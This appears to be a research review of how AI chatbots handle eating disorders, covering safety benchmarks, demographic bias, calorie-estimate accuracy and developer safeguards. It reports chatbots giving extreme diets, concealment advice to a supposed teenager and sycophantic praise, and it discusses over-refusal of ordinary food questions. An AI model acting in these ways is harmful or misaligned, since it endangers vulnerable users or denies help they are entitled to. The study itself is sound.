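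GeekWire reported that the eating disorder scores clustered around a neutral baseline. The clinicians recorded both helpful and harmful behaviour within each reply, so a near-neutral score can reflect a mix of the two. GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behaviour but also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled severe cases better than subtle ones.

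One plausible reason for the gap between the two subjects is that people often describe disordered eating as discipline or fitness, while talk of suicide rarely sounds like a healthy goal. But the clinicians wrote different conversations for each subject, and those about eating disorders may have been harder. A fairer comparison would need conversations that human clinicians found equally difficult.

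mpathic is a for-profit company, and leading AI companies pay it to help improve their models. It acknowledges that it may have tested its own clients' products. This could make it reluctant to embarrass a client, but it also has a commercial reason to find problems that it can then offer to fix. The benchmark's use of clinicians is a real strength, and its general finding agrees with that of Wang and colleagues. The ranking of individual models deserves more caution until someone without these ties repeats the test.

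### Naming a described case

Models do far better when researchers describe a patient and ask what is wrong. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written case of restrictive eating in a patient of low, average or higher weight. It then compared the model's answers with those of the clinicians in the test Linardon describes.

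| Patient's weight | ChatGPT recognised a possible eating disorder | Clinicians recognised one |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% |
| Average | 100% | 21% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% |

ChatGPT also recommended specialist treatment every time, whereas most of the clinicians did not. In a separate case of binge eating disorder, it identified the problem in every run, compared with 59% of a community sample. Gemini-3 and Claude-4.5 gave similar results.

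ChatGPT was given each prompt 20 times. It was consistent on two well-constructed cases, but this doesn't show how it would do on a wide range of patients. The clinicians' answers had already been published, so the cases may have been in the models' training data. Still, the results make it hard to argue that current models simply lack knowledge about eating disorders.

Someone who writes a case for such a test makes the condition easier to recognize. They choose the relevant symptoms, leave out most of the patient's other concerns, put everything in one paragraph and ask what is wrong. A user who wants a diet may mention a single symptom in passing, present it as an achievement, and ask only for a menu.

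Linardon notes that the evidence that models can detect mental illness comes mostly from structured cases in controlled settings. A more revealing experiment would give a model the same forum post twice, asking it once to answer the writer and once to say whether the writer might be ill. If the model recognised the illness only when asked, developers would need to get it to apply that ability when it replies to users. If it missed the illness both times, it would need better training on what such posts look like. Wang and colleagues did not ask their models for a diagnosis, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

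### Body size

In the study by Wang and colleagues, scores differed most by users' body size. Replies to low-BMI profiles scored about 15 points higher than replies to high-BMI profiles for Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher for Qwen. These gaps were larger than any model's gain from a disclosure. A user in a larger body was more likely to receive risky advice when the question and the rest of the profile were the same.

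Some of this difference may be justified, because each of these profiles also gave a goal below the user's current BMI. Such a goal is itself alarming in someone already dangerously thin, and a model should respond to it with great caution, but many doctors might support it for someone with a high BMI. The comparison therefore mixes a reasonable response to medical danger with a possible stereotype about who has eating disorders. Profiles that gave the user's BMI without a goal would help to separate the two.

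The stereotype is still probably part of the explanation. All the questions came from an eating disorder forum, and most of the profiles mentioned an eating disorder. Someone in a larger body who writes that they are relapsing needs protection from diet tips just as a thin person does. The judge, Claude, probably didn't create the gap by sharing the stereotype. If it had thought of thin users as more vulnerable, it should have marked diet advice to them more harshly, which would have narrowed the gap.

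ChatGPT showed little sign of the same bias on the written case. It missed the eating disorder in only two of 20 runs when the patient had a higher weight, too few to draw firm conclusions from. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that a model may recognize that people of any size can have an eating disorder and still give larger users riskier advice.

### Race

Differences by race were smaller, generally less than five points, but all three models that Wang and colleagues tested gave safer replies to White users than to Black or Asian users. The safety of replies did not differ significantly between Black and Asian users.

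*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects when models had to make a diagnosis. The researchers wrote 1,152 short cases, changing details such as the patient's race, gender and income while keeping the symptoms the same. They gave the cases to ten models from five families, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, and asked for the single most likely diagnosis.

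When the symptoms clearly matched anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the models diagnosed it in only 23.6% of cases, and the rate varied widely by race. It was 46.4% for Asian patients, 25.4% for White patients, 15.6% for Black patients and 7.4% for Latine patients (a gender-neutral term for people of Latin American origin).

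Many of the other patients were diagnosed with depression instead. This happened to 62% of Black and 71% of Latine patients, compared with 24.8% of White patients. Low-income patients were also less likely than wealthier ones to be diagnosed with anorexia (20.1% versus 27.2%). Someone who asks a chatbot what is wrong and hears only about depression may still look for help, but they could spend months in treatment before anyone asks about their eating.

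The study shows that the models' answers changed with the patient's identity, but not which answers were right. In one of the ambiguous cases printed in the paper, the patient was withdrawn, had lost their appetite and denied being preoccupied with food or weight, so depression would have been a reasonable diagnosis. The models also had to choose one answer, so a slight preference was enough to change the diagnosis completely. If they had been able to list several possibilities, they might have mentioned anorexia for far more patients.

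Some results are surprisingly extreme. In 720 attempts, the ten models never diagnosed a White woman with depression. The researchers say the symptoms were identical within each matched pair of cases, but a split this sharp across five model families is a good reason for someone else to check the cases and repeat the test. The study also left out GPT-5 and Gemini and included models as old as GPT-3.5.

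Both studies found that models serve Black patients worse than White ones. Their results differ for Asian patients, who were the most likely to receive an anorexia diagnosis in one study but got less safe advice than White users in the other. McCalla and colleagues suggest that models may have absorbed a cultural association between Asian people and thinness. If so, this could make a model more likely to diagnose anorexia without making its advice any safer.

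### Gender and the name of the illness

The evidence on gender is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that women received slightly safer replies than men, as the stereotype would predict. But in McCalla and colleagues' ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed anorexia less often in women (17.5%) than in men (29.8%). The pattern reversed among Latine patients. Women received the diagnosis in 99 of 720 attempts and men in only 7. An average for all men would hide how rarely the models considered anorexia in Latine men.

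In an earlier study, ChatGPT-4 rated eating disorder symptoms as almost equally severe in women and men. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, took 30 published cases of anorexia or bulimia and rewrote each one to describe a woman or a man living with a female or male partner. Sexual orientation made no difference to the symptom scores. ChatGPT-4 did rate the men's mental quality of life slightly lower, although the researchers knew of no evidence that this is true of real patients. The cases came from papers about patients with a known diagnosis, so, like the clear cases in McCalla and colleagues' study, they left little room for a stereotype to affect the ratings.

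Few of these studies included people who are neither men nor women. Pucci and colleagues did, and all three models they tested refused prompts from nonbinary users least often. The difference was small for Qwen and Gemma, but Llama fully refused 47% of prompts from nonbinary users, compared with 57% from women and 67% from men. The requests did not justify this difference, since the researchers had combined each gender with the same set of questions.

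How often Llama refused also depended on the name of the illness. It fully refused 82% of prompts that mentioned "anorexia nervosa" but only 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. Pucci and colleagues suspect that models protect people less when their illness appears less often in training data. Part of the difference could be appropriate, because a simple answer about whether someone may eat a food might do less harm in one illness than in another. But that cannot explain why the refusal rate was only 73% for prompts that said just "anorexia", the everyday name for anorexia nervosa.

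## Errors and harms in calorie counts and meal plans

A chatbot's answer to a question about food can go wrong in three ways. The numbers may be false. A meal plan may supply too little food, or the wrong food, for the person who asked. Or the numbers may be correct and still do harm, because counting calories is part of the person's eating disorder.

More accurate models would give fewer false numbers and, if they knew enough about the user, write better meal plans. But accuracy doesn't help people whose illness gets worse when they count calories, and they may find a reliable count harder to ignore.

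### How accurate the estimates are

Most studies report the average percentage error, which doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. If a model estimates one meal 30% too high and another 30% too low, its average error is 30%, even if the total for the two meals is about right.

Written descriptions should be easier to estimate from than photographs because the user can state the amounts. Carrillo-Larco (2025), in *LLMs for energy and macronutrients estimation using only text data*, gave an open-weight model lists from a national survey of everything US adolescents had eaten in a day, including the weight of each item. The model's energy estimates differed from the values the survey had calculated by 29% on average. After further training on about 1,100 similar lists, the error fell to about 9%. Real users would probably get worse results because the survey had standardised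 the names and quantities, while someone who types "a bowl of pasta" supplies much less information.

*Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 52 photographs of weighed food, with cutlery beside the plate to show scale. The average energy error was 36% for both ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) tested eight newer models on photographs from a feeding trial, in which researchers provide the meals, and found average errors of 24% to 33% per meal. The studies used different photographs, so they can't be compared exactly, but progress seems to have been modest.

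The newer study found that a model's estimates can be nearly right when averaged over many people but far off for any one person. Even with photographs from before and after each meal, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates of a whole day's intake mostly ranged from 41% too low to 40% too high.

No company's models are consistently the best. *Geometry-Enhanced Portion Estimation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) had five leading models estimate the weight of each food in 100 dishes. The average error was 35% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39% for GPT-5.5, 51% for Claude Fable 5 and 53% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Claude models underestimated large piles of food less than the others but made bigger mistakes on ordinary portions. The researchers were developing their own estimation tool and chose dishes with several foods, which are harder to estimate. The models would probably do better with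 a single food on a plate.

These tests leave out mistakes people make when recording their own meals, such as forgetting to photograph a snack. Researchers can account for those mistakes by using doubly labelled water, which contains harmless tracer atoms. The rate at which the tracers leave the body shows how much energy a person burns, which roughly equals what they eat if their weight is stable. *Limited validity of an AI-powered app for dietary assessment* (2026) used this method to check the photo app SNAQ with 20 women with obesity. The app underestimated their intake by 25% on average, according to the review *Precision nutrition in diabetic foot ulcers*.

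In an earlier study, trained people, rather than software, judged the photographs. They underestimated intake by more, about 36%, but their errors varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 15% compared with 51% for the app. A clinician could roughly correct an error that is similar for everyone, but not one that varies as much from person to person as the app's.

### Where the errors come from

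Portion size is a large source of error. A photograph doesn't show how deep a bowl is or what lies under the sauce. When Fridolfsson and colleagues first tried simple instructions, the models defaulted to typical serving sizes and could not distinguish small portions from large ones. Telling the models to compare the food with other objects in the picture helped, but they still underestimated large portions. ChatGPT estimated one large lentil curry at about half its actual weight.

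Models' calorie estimates also skew towards a typical serving even when the exact weight is given. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu, 2026) tested seven models on 168 foods, each at nine weights from a quarter of a standard portion to four standard portions, and compared their answers with a US government database. Doubling the weight of a food doubles its energy, but all seven models' estimates rose more slowly than the weight.

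Riccio and colleagues measured this with a number called elasticity:

Change in estimate = (change in weight)^elasticity

At the correct elasticity of 1, doubling the food's weight doubles the estimate. At 0.7, it raises the estimate by only about 62%. The seven models ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. The four worst overestimated a quarter portion by 47% to 130% and underestimated a quadruple portion by 20% to 34%. Their average estimates for standard portions were no more than 10% too high, so a test that used only normal servings would have missed the problem.

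Someone who restricts their eating and records small portions would therefore see calorie totals that are too high. If a model overstates each portion by 47%, a person who stops at their own calorie limit has eaten about a third less than the record shows, which makes the restriction more severe than they intended.

The four worst models' typical errors were only 11% to 21% when Riccio and colleagues asked them how much energy 100 grams of each food contained, but they mostly failed to scale those estimates to the stated weight. When code did the multiplication, the errors for very small and very large portions shrank considerably. Asking the models to reason step by step also helped.

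The wording of the request also affected the models' performance. The main test gave them detailed instructions written for a food-logging app. When the researchers instead asked a plain question, as a chatbot user might, six of the seven models had a marked problem with scaling. The study tested only open-weight models, so it does not show how commercial chatbots would perform. One of the researchers owns a company that runs a food-logging app, though the study did not test any commercial product.

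Hidden ingredients are another source of error, since a photograph may not show the oil in a pan or the sugar in a sauce. *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5* (Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-5 on 195 dishes, giving it increasing amounts of information about them.

| Information given to ChatGPT-5 | Average energy error, all 195 dishes | Average energy error, 25 dishes weighed by nutritionists |
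|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 31% | 20% |
| Photograph plus fats, sweeteners, dairy fat content and type of meat | 24% | 14% |
| Photograph plus all ingredients and their amounts | 14% | 7% |

The extra details in the second row cut the average error for fat by about a third but barely changed the errors for protein and carbohydrate. The weighed dishes had lower errors throughout, which suggests that some of the other reference values were unreliable. About half of the 195 dishes came from a recipe website, where a user's photograph may not match the portion described.

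Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026), in *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, tested three Claude models and concluded that portion size was the main problem. They based this on the finding that, for about 80% of the Japanese meals, the energy estimate agreed closely with the model's own figures for fat, protein and carbohydrate. That agreement shows only that the figures were consistent with each other, because an estimate based on the wrong recipe can still add up correctly. The comparison by Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues is more informative because it changed the information available to the model.

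Models occasionally misidentify the food. In one of Fridolfsson and colleagues' pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook scrambled eggs for pasta and overestimated the carbohydrate by 1,788%. A user might notice an error that large, but a wrong but plausible guess is harder to spot. In a preliminary test by Nakagawa and Yamamoto, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the same energy figure for nearly 18% of packaged foods. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually gave no figure when no nutrition label was visible.

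### Errors that add up

When someone follows a chatbot's numbers for weeks, the direction of an error matters more than its size, because errors in the same direction add up. A plan that supplies 15% less food than a person needs each day leaves them short by four and a half days' food after 30 days.

If each day's error is still typically 15%, but is random and as likely to be too high as too low, the errors largely cancel. The typical error in the monthly total is 0.15 × √30, or about 0.8 of a day's food, which is less than 3% of the month's food.

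Errors cancel like this only if they are independent. Someone who eats the same breakfast every day gets the same error every day. If a model's estimates drift towards a typical serving, a person with anorexia who always eats small portions would also keep getting estimates that are wrong in the same direction.

Errors in calorie counts can affect what someone does that day, even if they cancel out over a month. A person with an eating disorder who sees a total that is 40% too high may eat less that evening, and won't necessarily make up for it when a later estimate is too low.

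### Meal plans for adolescents

Diet plans that supply too little food are especially risky for adolescents because they are still growing. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) posed as four invented 15-year-olds, two girls and two boys, all medically overweight or obese. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity for three-day weight loss plans, then compared the resulting 60 days of menus with a dietitian's plan for each adolescent.

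The paper's figures imply that the chatbots' menus supplied about 31% less energy than the dietitian's on average. Over 30 days, a teenager who followed them would fall short of the dietitian's plan by more than nine days' worth of food. Individual menus ranged from about as much energy as the dietitian's to less than half as much.

By the same calculation, the menus contained about 46% less carbohydrate and nearly a fifth less protein and fat. Protein and fat were high only as a share of a much smaller total. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* (2026) wrongly reported that the chatbots suggested too much protein and fat, and the paper's own discussion wrongly describes the protein as an increase.

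Bad arithmetic probably explains only part of the gap. The chatbots wrote the weight-loss plans that the invented teenagers asked for. The dietitian first decided whether each teenager should lose weight, as the chatbots should have done for a 15-year-old. She or he then restricted energy moderately for the two with obesity and did not restrict it for the two who were overweight. Another dietitian might have set somewhat different amounts, so the exact percentage depends partly on one professional's judgement.

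The chatbots also lacked facts that a dietitian would normally ask for, because the prompts gave the teenager's age, sex, height and weight but not their medical history or current eating. Stephanie Partridge, who studies public health and nutrition at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that teenagers should restrict calories only under professional supervision. She thought very low-calorie diets could raise their risk of disordered eating.

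The study does not show what teenagers do with such plans. Rebecca Raeside, another researcher at the University of Sydney, pointed out that teenagers had not written the prompts. The young people she works with often combine chatbot answers with other information, so they may not follow a plan exactly. But those who most want to lose weight may follow it more strictly. Bilen and colleagues cite a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19 in which about a quarter wanted to be thinner. About 31% had looked for information about healthy eating online, including from ChatGPT, while only 10.5% had consulted a family doctor about it.

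Plans for adults have done better in some tests. *Diet Quality and Caloric Accuracy in AI-Generated Diet Plans* (2025) scored weight loss plans from three chatbots on a standard index of diet quality. All three scored fairly high overall but did worst on the balance of nutrients. ChatGPT 4.0 came closest to the requested amount of energy. The researchers had chosen that amount, so the chatbots didn't have to make the decision they got wrong for the adolescents. Bilen and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT-4o was given a target and its menus still missed it by 10% to 22%.

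### A dangerous salt substitute

A chatbot can also give an answer without accounting for how the person will use it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide, bought online, for three months. Bromide is toxic when it builds up in the body. He went to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate. He recovered after a three-week stay.

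His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors thought the advice the man read was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning, and such advice could be chemically reasonable but dangerous when applied to food.

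The doctors did not diagnose an eating disorder, although the man ate an extremely restrictive diet and had several vitamin deficiencies. His case shows that bad dietary advice from a chatbot can seriously harm someone who isn't trying to lose weight, but a single case can't show how often this happens. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of use, which tell people not to rely on its products as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice.

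### Who might benefit

The usual alternatives to a chatbot are also inaccurate. Fridolfsson and colleagues note that people's own reports of what they eat typically misstate energy intake by 20% to 50%. An error of about 30% from a photograph is therefore no worse than that of many food diaries, and a photograph takes much less effort. Such an estimate could help someone who only wants a rough idea of what they eat, or a researcher interested in the average for a large group. It isn't precise enough for a person with diabetes who adjusts their insulin to the carbohydrate in each meal.

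Chatbots also answer general nutrition questions fairly well. Bilen and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT correctly answered about 84% of the questions on a nutrition knowledge test, though dietitians found its answers of limited practical use. They also describe a systematic review in which most studies found ChatGPT's meal planning and dietary advice satisfactory, and a few found it as good as a dietitian's or better. This may help someone who is well and cannot afford a dietitian or faces a long wait to see one.

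There is less evidence about whether good answers improve health. A review of chatbots that support adolescents' nutrition and exercise, also cited by Bilen and colleagues, found only five relevant studies. Young people generally used and accepted the chatbots, but the few results on weight and behaviour were mixed.

*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* (2026) describes a trial with a better outcome, in which people who used Therabot, a generative chatbot built for mental health treatment, had a greater reduction in eating disorder symptoms after four weeks than people on a waiting list. More than 70 specialists had helped refine Therabot. Because the trial tested therapy rather than nutrition advice, it provides little evidence about what happens when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for a meal plan.

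### When accuracy does not help

Medvedeva, Boyko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and mental health*, tested how five chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, character.ai and two Russian services, YandexGPT and GigaChat) respond to dangerous requests. Writing as someone of normal weight who felt fat and urgently wanted to lose weight, they asked for an extreme diet and then for an even harsher one.

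All five chatbots warned about sudden weight loss, gave general rules for a healthy lifestyle and recommended seeing a nutritionist, but then provided the extreme diet, so these replies were partial refusals. Only two refused the harsher diet. None told the user that their weight was normal, and only one suggested a psychologist. More accurate arithmetic would not have made these replies safer, because it would only have brought the diets closer to the dangerous target.

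The study is a short conference abstract that omits how many times the researchers repeated each request and, in most cases, which version of the chatbot they used. It therefore shows that five widely available services could fail in the same way, but not how often they do.

Clinicians then have to deal with the advice in treatment. Stephanie Kile, a dietitian at Equip, an American eating disorder treatment programme, told Science News Explores that some of her patients had already turned to chatbots. When a chatbot supports patients' unhealthy beliefs about their weight, she said, they find it harder to accept her advice. A patient may believe what she tells them about nutrition but say, "I just don't think it applies to me," and side with the chatbot.

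A patient like this may have two accurate accounts of what people need to eat and choose the one that fits the illness. Kile says that talking openly about these doubts often leads patients to trust her more. This is one clinician's experience, and she would never have met patients who trusted a chatbot enough to avoid treatment.

### Does counting cause eating disorders?

It is hard to tell whether calorie tracking helps cause eating disorders or only accompanies them. Tracking could plausibly do harm, because a daily limit is another strict food rule, and a chatbot makes the limit easier to apply by giving a calorie count for any meal.

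People who are preoccupied with food have more reason to start counting calories, so a survey could find more eating disorder symptoms among people who track their eating even if tracking had no effect on anyone. Many people count for a while, lose interest and stop, but their experience does not show that counting is safe for someone with a history of anorexia.

A randomised trial could separate these explanations by assigning some people to track and others not to. Researchers could not ethically ask people with anorexia to count calories to see whether they got worse, so such a trial would have to recruit people at low risk. A reassuring result would be weak evidence about the people clinicians worry about most. Researchers might learn more by measuring symptoms in a large group of teenagers before any of them started tracking, then following them for several years. They would still need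 to account for other reasons why some began to count.

Tracking could also keep an eating disorder going without having caused it, and for someone who is already ill, this matters more than how the illness began. Burger and Ghosh warn that feedback based only on a calorie count can reinforce disordered behaviour even though it seems objective. A chatbot that praises a user for staying under a limit gives this kind of feedback, whether or not its calorie total is right.

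Counting can also have a place in treatment. *Validity of an AI-Assisted Dietary Recording Application* (2026) tested a food-recording app with young people in hospital for anorexia, as a possible aid for families helping to manage their nutrition. The median daily energy estimate was within about 1% of the dietitians', although the app was less reliable for individual patients. The study did not test whether using the app helped anyone recover. Because these patients were receiving nutritional therapy, staff would take a low total as a sign that someone needed to eat more, whereas a person with anorexia who sees the same total alone on their phone may take it as a success.

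## Safeguards for chatbots and how they are tested

Someone with an eating disorder usually talks to a chatbot alone, so the developer's safeguards may be all that prevents a harmful answer. Large developers write rules for their models, train the models to follow them, run separate software that monitors conversations, treat teenagers more cautiously, refer people to help, and keep checking for problems after release. Most of these safeguards fail when nothing in the conversation reveals the illness, which is often the case.

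### Written policies

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists promoting eating disorders among the uses the company prohibits. Such a policy only has an effect when someone applies it. Staff may consult it when they review an account, and engineers can turn it into training examples or software instructions. The policy works best against people who deliberately make pro-ana material, such as a user who builds an anorexia "coach" for others.

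"Promotion" is a poor description of what most people with eating disorders do with a chatbot. Someone who asks for a stricter diet, for example, isn't promoting anything. Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr also relied on the word in 2012 without defining it, but they applied it to public posts, which it fits better.

Developers therefore also need rules for the model's own replies. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, especially in difficult situations. Because it describes intended behavior, it cannot show how often the models comply.

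### Training and standing instructions

Developers train a model partly by rewarding replies they consider appropriate. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it bases these rewards on people's preferences and on examples that reflect its own idea of Claude's character. In-house experts advise on how Claude should handle sensitive conversations. The company also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes each conversation in Anthropic's own app.

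Training affects every reply, so nothing has to trigger it. But the model still has to recognise the situation, and it may not correct course easily once a conversation has gone wrong. Anthropic tested this by having its models continue real conversations that users had begun with older versions of Claude. When the conversations involved mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. In a similar test for sycophancy, it corrected course only 10% of the time.

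Anthropic had not selected the second set for bad replies, so some of those conversations may have needed no correction. The company also blames a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, but its pushback could feel excessive. This trade-off is hard to manage with eating disorders because a person with anorexia may need a warm reply to keep talking, but a model that has praised their discipline for twenty messages must also be able to stop praising it.

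Safeguards in a system prompt apply only where a developer puts them, so a company that builds a diet app on the same model has to write its own.

### Classifiers that watch the conversation

A classifier is a smaller model that scans a conversation for a particular kind of danger. Anthropic uses one that detects suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including in fiction, and then shows a banner with sources of help. Anthropic does not mention eating disorders in its description of the classifier, so a conversation about restricting food might not trigger the banner unless the user also talks about self-harm.

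The mental health chatbot Ash has a similar classifier for suicide and self-injury. Stamatis and colleagues checked how well it worked in 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. An LLM judge flagged possible cases, and clinicians reviewed those that the classifier had missed. The clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of the missed cases, and the chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

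One user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for these feelings. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot still interpreted it correctly and offered help. Instagram's word filters had a similar problem with altered spellings, but here a single user had made up the code and explained it earlier in the conversation.

The two safeguards worked because when one failed, the other could still detect the problem. Ash's classifier does not cover eating disorders, so if the chatbot misses an eating disorder, nothing else in that system is likely to detect it.

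A classifier for eating disorders would be harder to build because requests for diet advice are very common and most come from people who are well. If the classifier flagged every such request, users would soon learn to ignore its warnings, but if it flagged only explicit disclosures, it would miss many people who are ill.

### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments behind the rules: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

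The company tells its models to take extra care with body image, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The rule on secrets is particularly relevant to eating disorders because ChatGPT gave a supposed 13-year-old advice on concealment in tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate earlier that year.

These protections apply when users give an age under 18 at sign-up, or through parental controls. OpenAI was also introducing software to predict users' ages. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version and can prove they are an adult. This is a sensible default because losing some convenience harms an adult less than losing protection could harm a 14-year-old.

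Age is only a rough guide to who needs protection from diet advice. A student who becomes ill at 17 may still be ill at 18, and many adults have eating disorders. A company could give the same protection to anyone who shows signs of an eating disorder, but it would then need to detect the illness rather than the user's age.

OpenAI called for industry-wide protections in its Teen Safety Blueprint, published in November 2025. In March 2026, it took a more practical step and released six safety policies for other developers to use, including one called "Harmful body ideals and behaviors" (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

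The policies are written instructions for a classifier. A developer gives the classifier a policy and a message or reply, and it checks whether the text breaks the policy. Developers can use the classifier to block text immediately or to look for problems in stored conversations. They can also edit the policy in plain language, which is easier than collecting thousands of examples to train a new classifier.

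OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they do not include all of its own internal safeguards. It published no accuracy figures with the announcement, so developers would have to measure how many harmful replies the body-image policy misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A policy on body ideals may also miss a meal plan that provides too little food but never mentions appearance.

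Anthropic instead requires users of its own app to be at least 18. When a user says they are younger, it reviews the account and disables it if it confirms the user is a minor. Anthropic was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of age. Until such a classifier works well, a minor who claims to be an adult will be treated as one.

### Referral to help

Chatbots refer people to help when the model detects signs of distress or a classifier triggers a banner. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis services in many countries. A local number is more useful than an American one to users outside the United States, but a crisis line is not always the right service for an eating disorder, because a person may need a specialist assessment without being in immediate danger.

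Referrals can also go out of date. NEDA closed its helpline in 2023, but a model's training data may include years of web pages that recommended it. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that Claude is therefore instructed to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. Another company's app may still give the old number if nobody has checked.

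A correct referral can also fail. Someone who does not think they are ill has little reason to call a helpline, and someone describing their illness for the first time may feel dismissed if the chatbot gives them only a phone number.

### Monitoring after release

Once a chatbot is in use, a company can review samples of conversations, follow up on complaints and look for accounts that break its rules. Complaints are a weak signal of harm related to eating disorders, because someone who wanted a restrictive diet and got one has no obvious reason to complain.

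The Ash audit shows how a company could look for failures without waiting for users to report them. But Stamatis and colleagues looked only for suicide and self-injury, and they warn that other risks may follow different patterns. Their clinicians read only the conversations that the LLM judge had flagged, so the true number of missed cases could be higher.

That problem would be worse in an audit for eating disorders, because many harmful conversations would look like ordinary questions about food. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful reply of this kind, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 20, which is enough to show that a problem exists but too few to measure small changes between versions. If the judge recognised only half of them, clinicians would see about ten. The company could estimate how many the judge missed by having clinicians also read some unflagged conversations,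 but they would need to read thousands to find even a few harmful replies.

Companies also need to repeat their checks whenever the software changes, as NEDA learned with Tessa.

### The cost of refusing and the cost of answering

A chatbot that refused every question about food or weight would turn away a father who wants to help his daughter finish dinner and a woman in recovery who no longer knows what an ordinary lunch looks like.

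Refusals might also discourage disclosure. In the small models that Pucci and colleagues tested, mentioning an eating disorder led to far more refusals than making a risky request did. A user who is refused after disclosing the illness can start a new conversation and not mention it. The model will then probably answer, but with less information about the user.

A chatbot that answers every request, with or without a warning, has the opposite fault, because the request may itself be a symptom. The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted want chatbots to respond with empathy and keep talking, without assisting disordered eating. For example, if someone asks for a plan to make up for a large meal, a chatbot could say that the meal seems to be bothering them and ask what has been happening. It could explain that it won't write the plan because strict rules after a big meal often make the next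 few days harder, then offer to help them work out what to say to a friend or a doctor.

Many other questions need a direct answer, such as how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The hardest requests fall in between. Winecoff and Klyman's experts, for example, disagreed about requests for ordinary weight-loss advice.

It is also unclear whether the recommended replies help people recover. They resemble what a therapist might say, but a therapist sees the patient again and can adjust the treatment. A trial could randomly assign people to chatbots that answer in different ways, then measure their symptoms and whether they seek treatment.

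### What benchmarks count as an eating disorder

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Its results depend heavily on which replies its designers count as harmful. In April 2024, MLCommons, an industry group that develops shared tests for AI, released v0.5, an early version of its safety benchmark. The eating disorder category in v0.5 left out dieting advice and body image.

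A practical argument for this choice is that raters can agree fairly easily that a reply encourages starvation, but may disagree about an ordinary weight-loss tip. But the narrow definition excluded most of what worried clinicians about Tessa, so a model could have given every user the same diet tips and still passed.

MLCommons replaced the early version with AILuminate in December 2024. AILuminate includes disordered eating in its category for suicide and self-harm, so one result covers both subjects. This can hide a weakness, because models may do much better on one than the other, as mpathic later found when it tested the two subjects separately.

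Anthropic also used to combine the subjects. It split them into separate tests for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of that model's system card. Its later system cards therefore report separate scores for disordered eating.

### Anthropic's test results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, describes two test sets of single messages about disordered eating in several languages. The first contains risky requests, and the second contains harmless questions about nutrition, fitness and health. Anthropic measures how often the model avoids helping with the harm in the first set and how often it refuses to answer in the second. Both sets are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

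Anthropic ran each test with and without the system prompt from its own app. The results without that prompt are closer to what another company gets when it builds a product on the model and adds no instructions. The table uses the most recent figures, from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, and converts the scores on risky requests into failure rates.

| Model | Harmful replies, no system prompt | Harmful replies, Anthropic's app | Harmless questions refused, no system prompt | Harmless questions refused, Anthropic's app |
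|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.31% |
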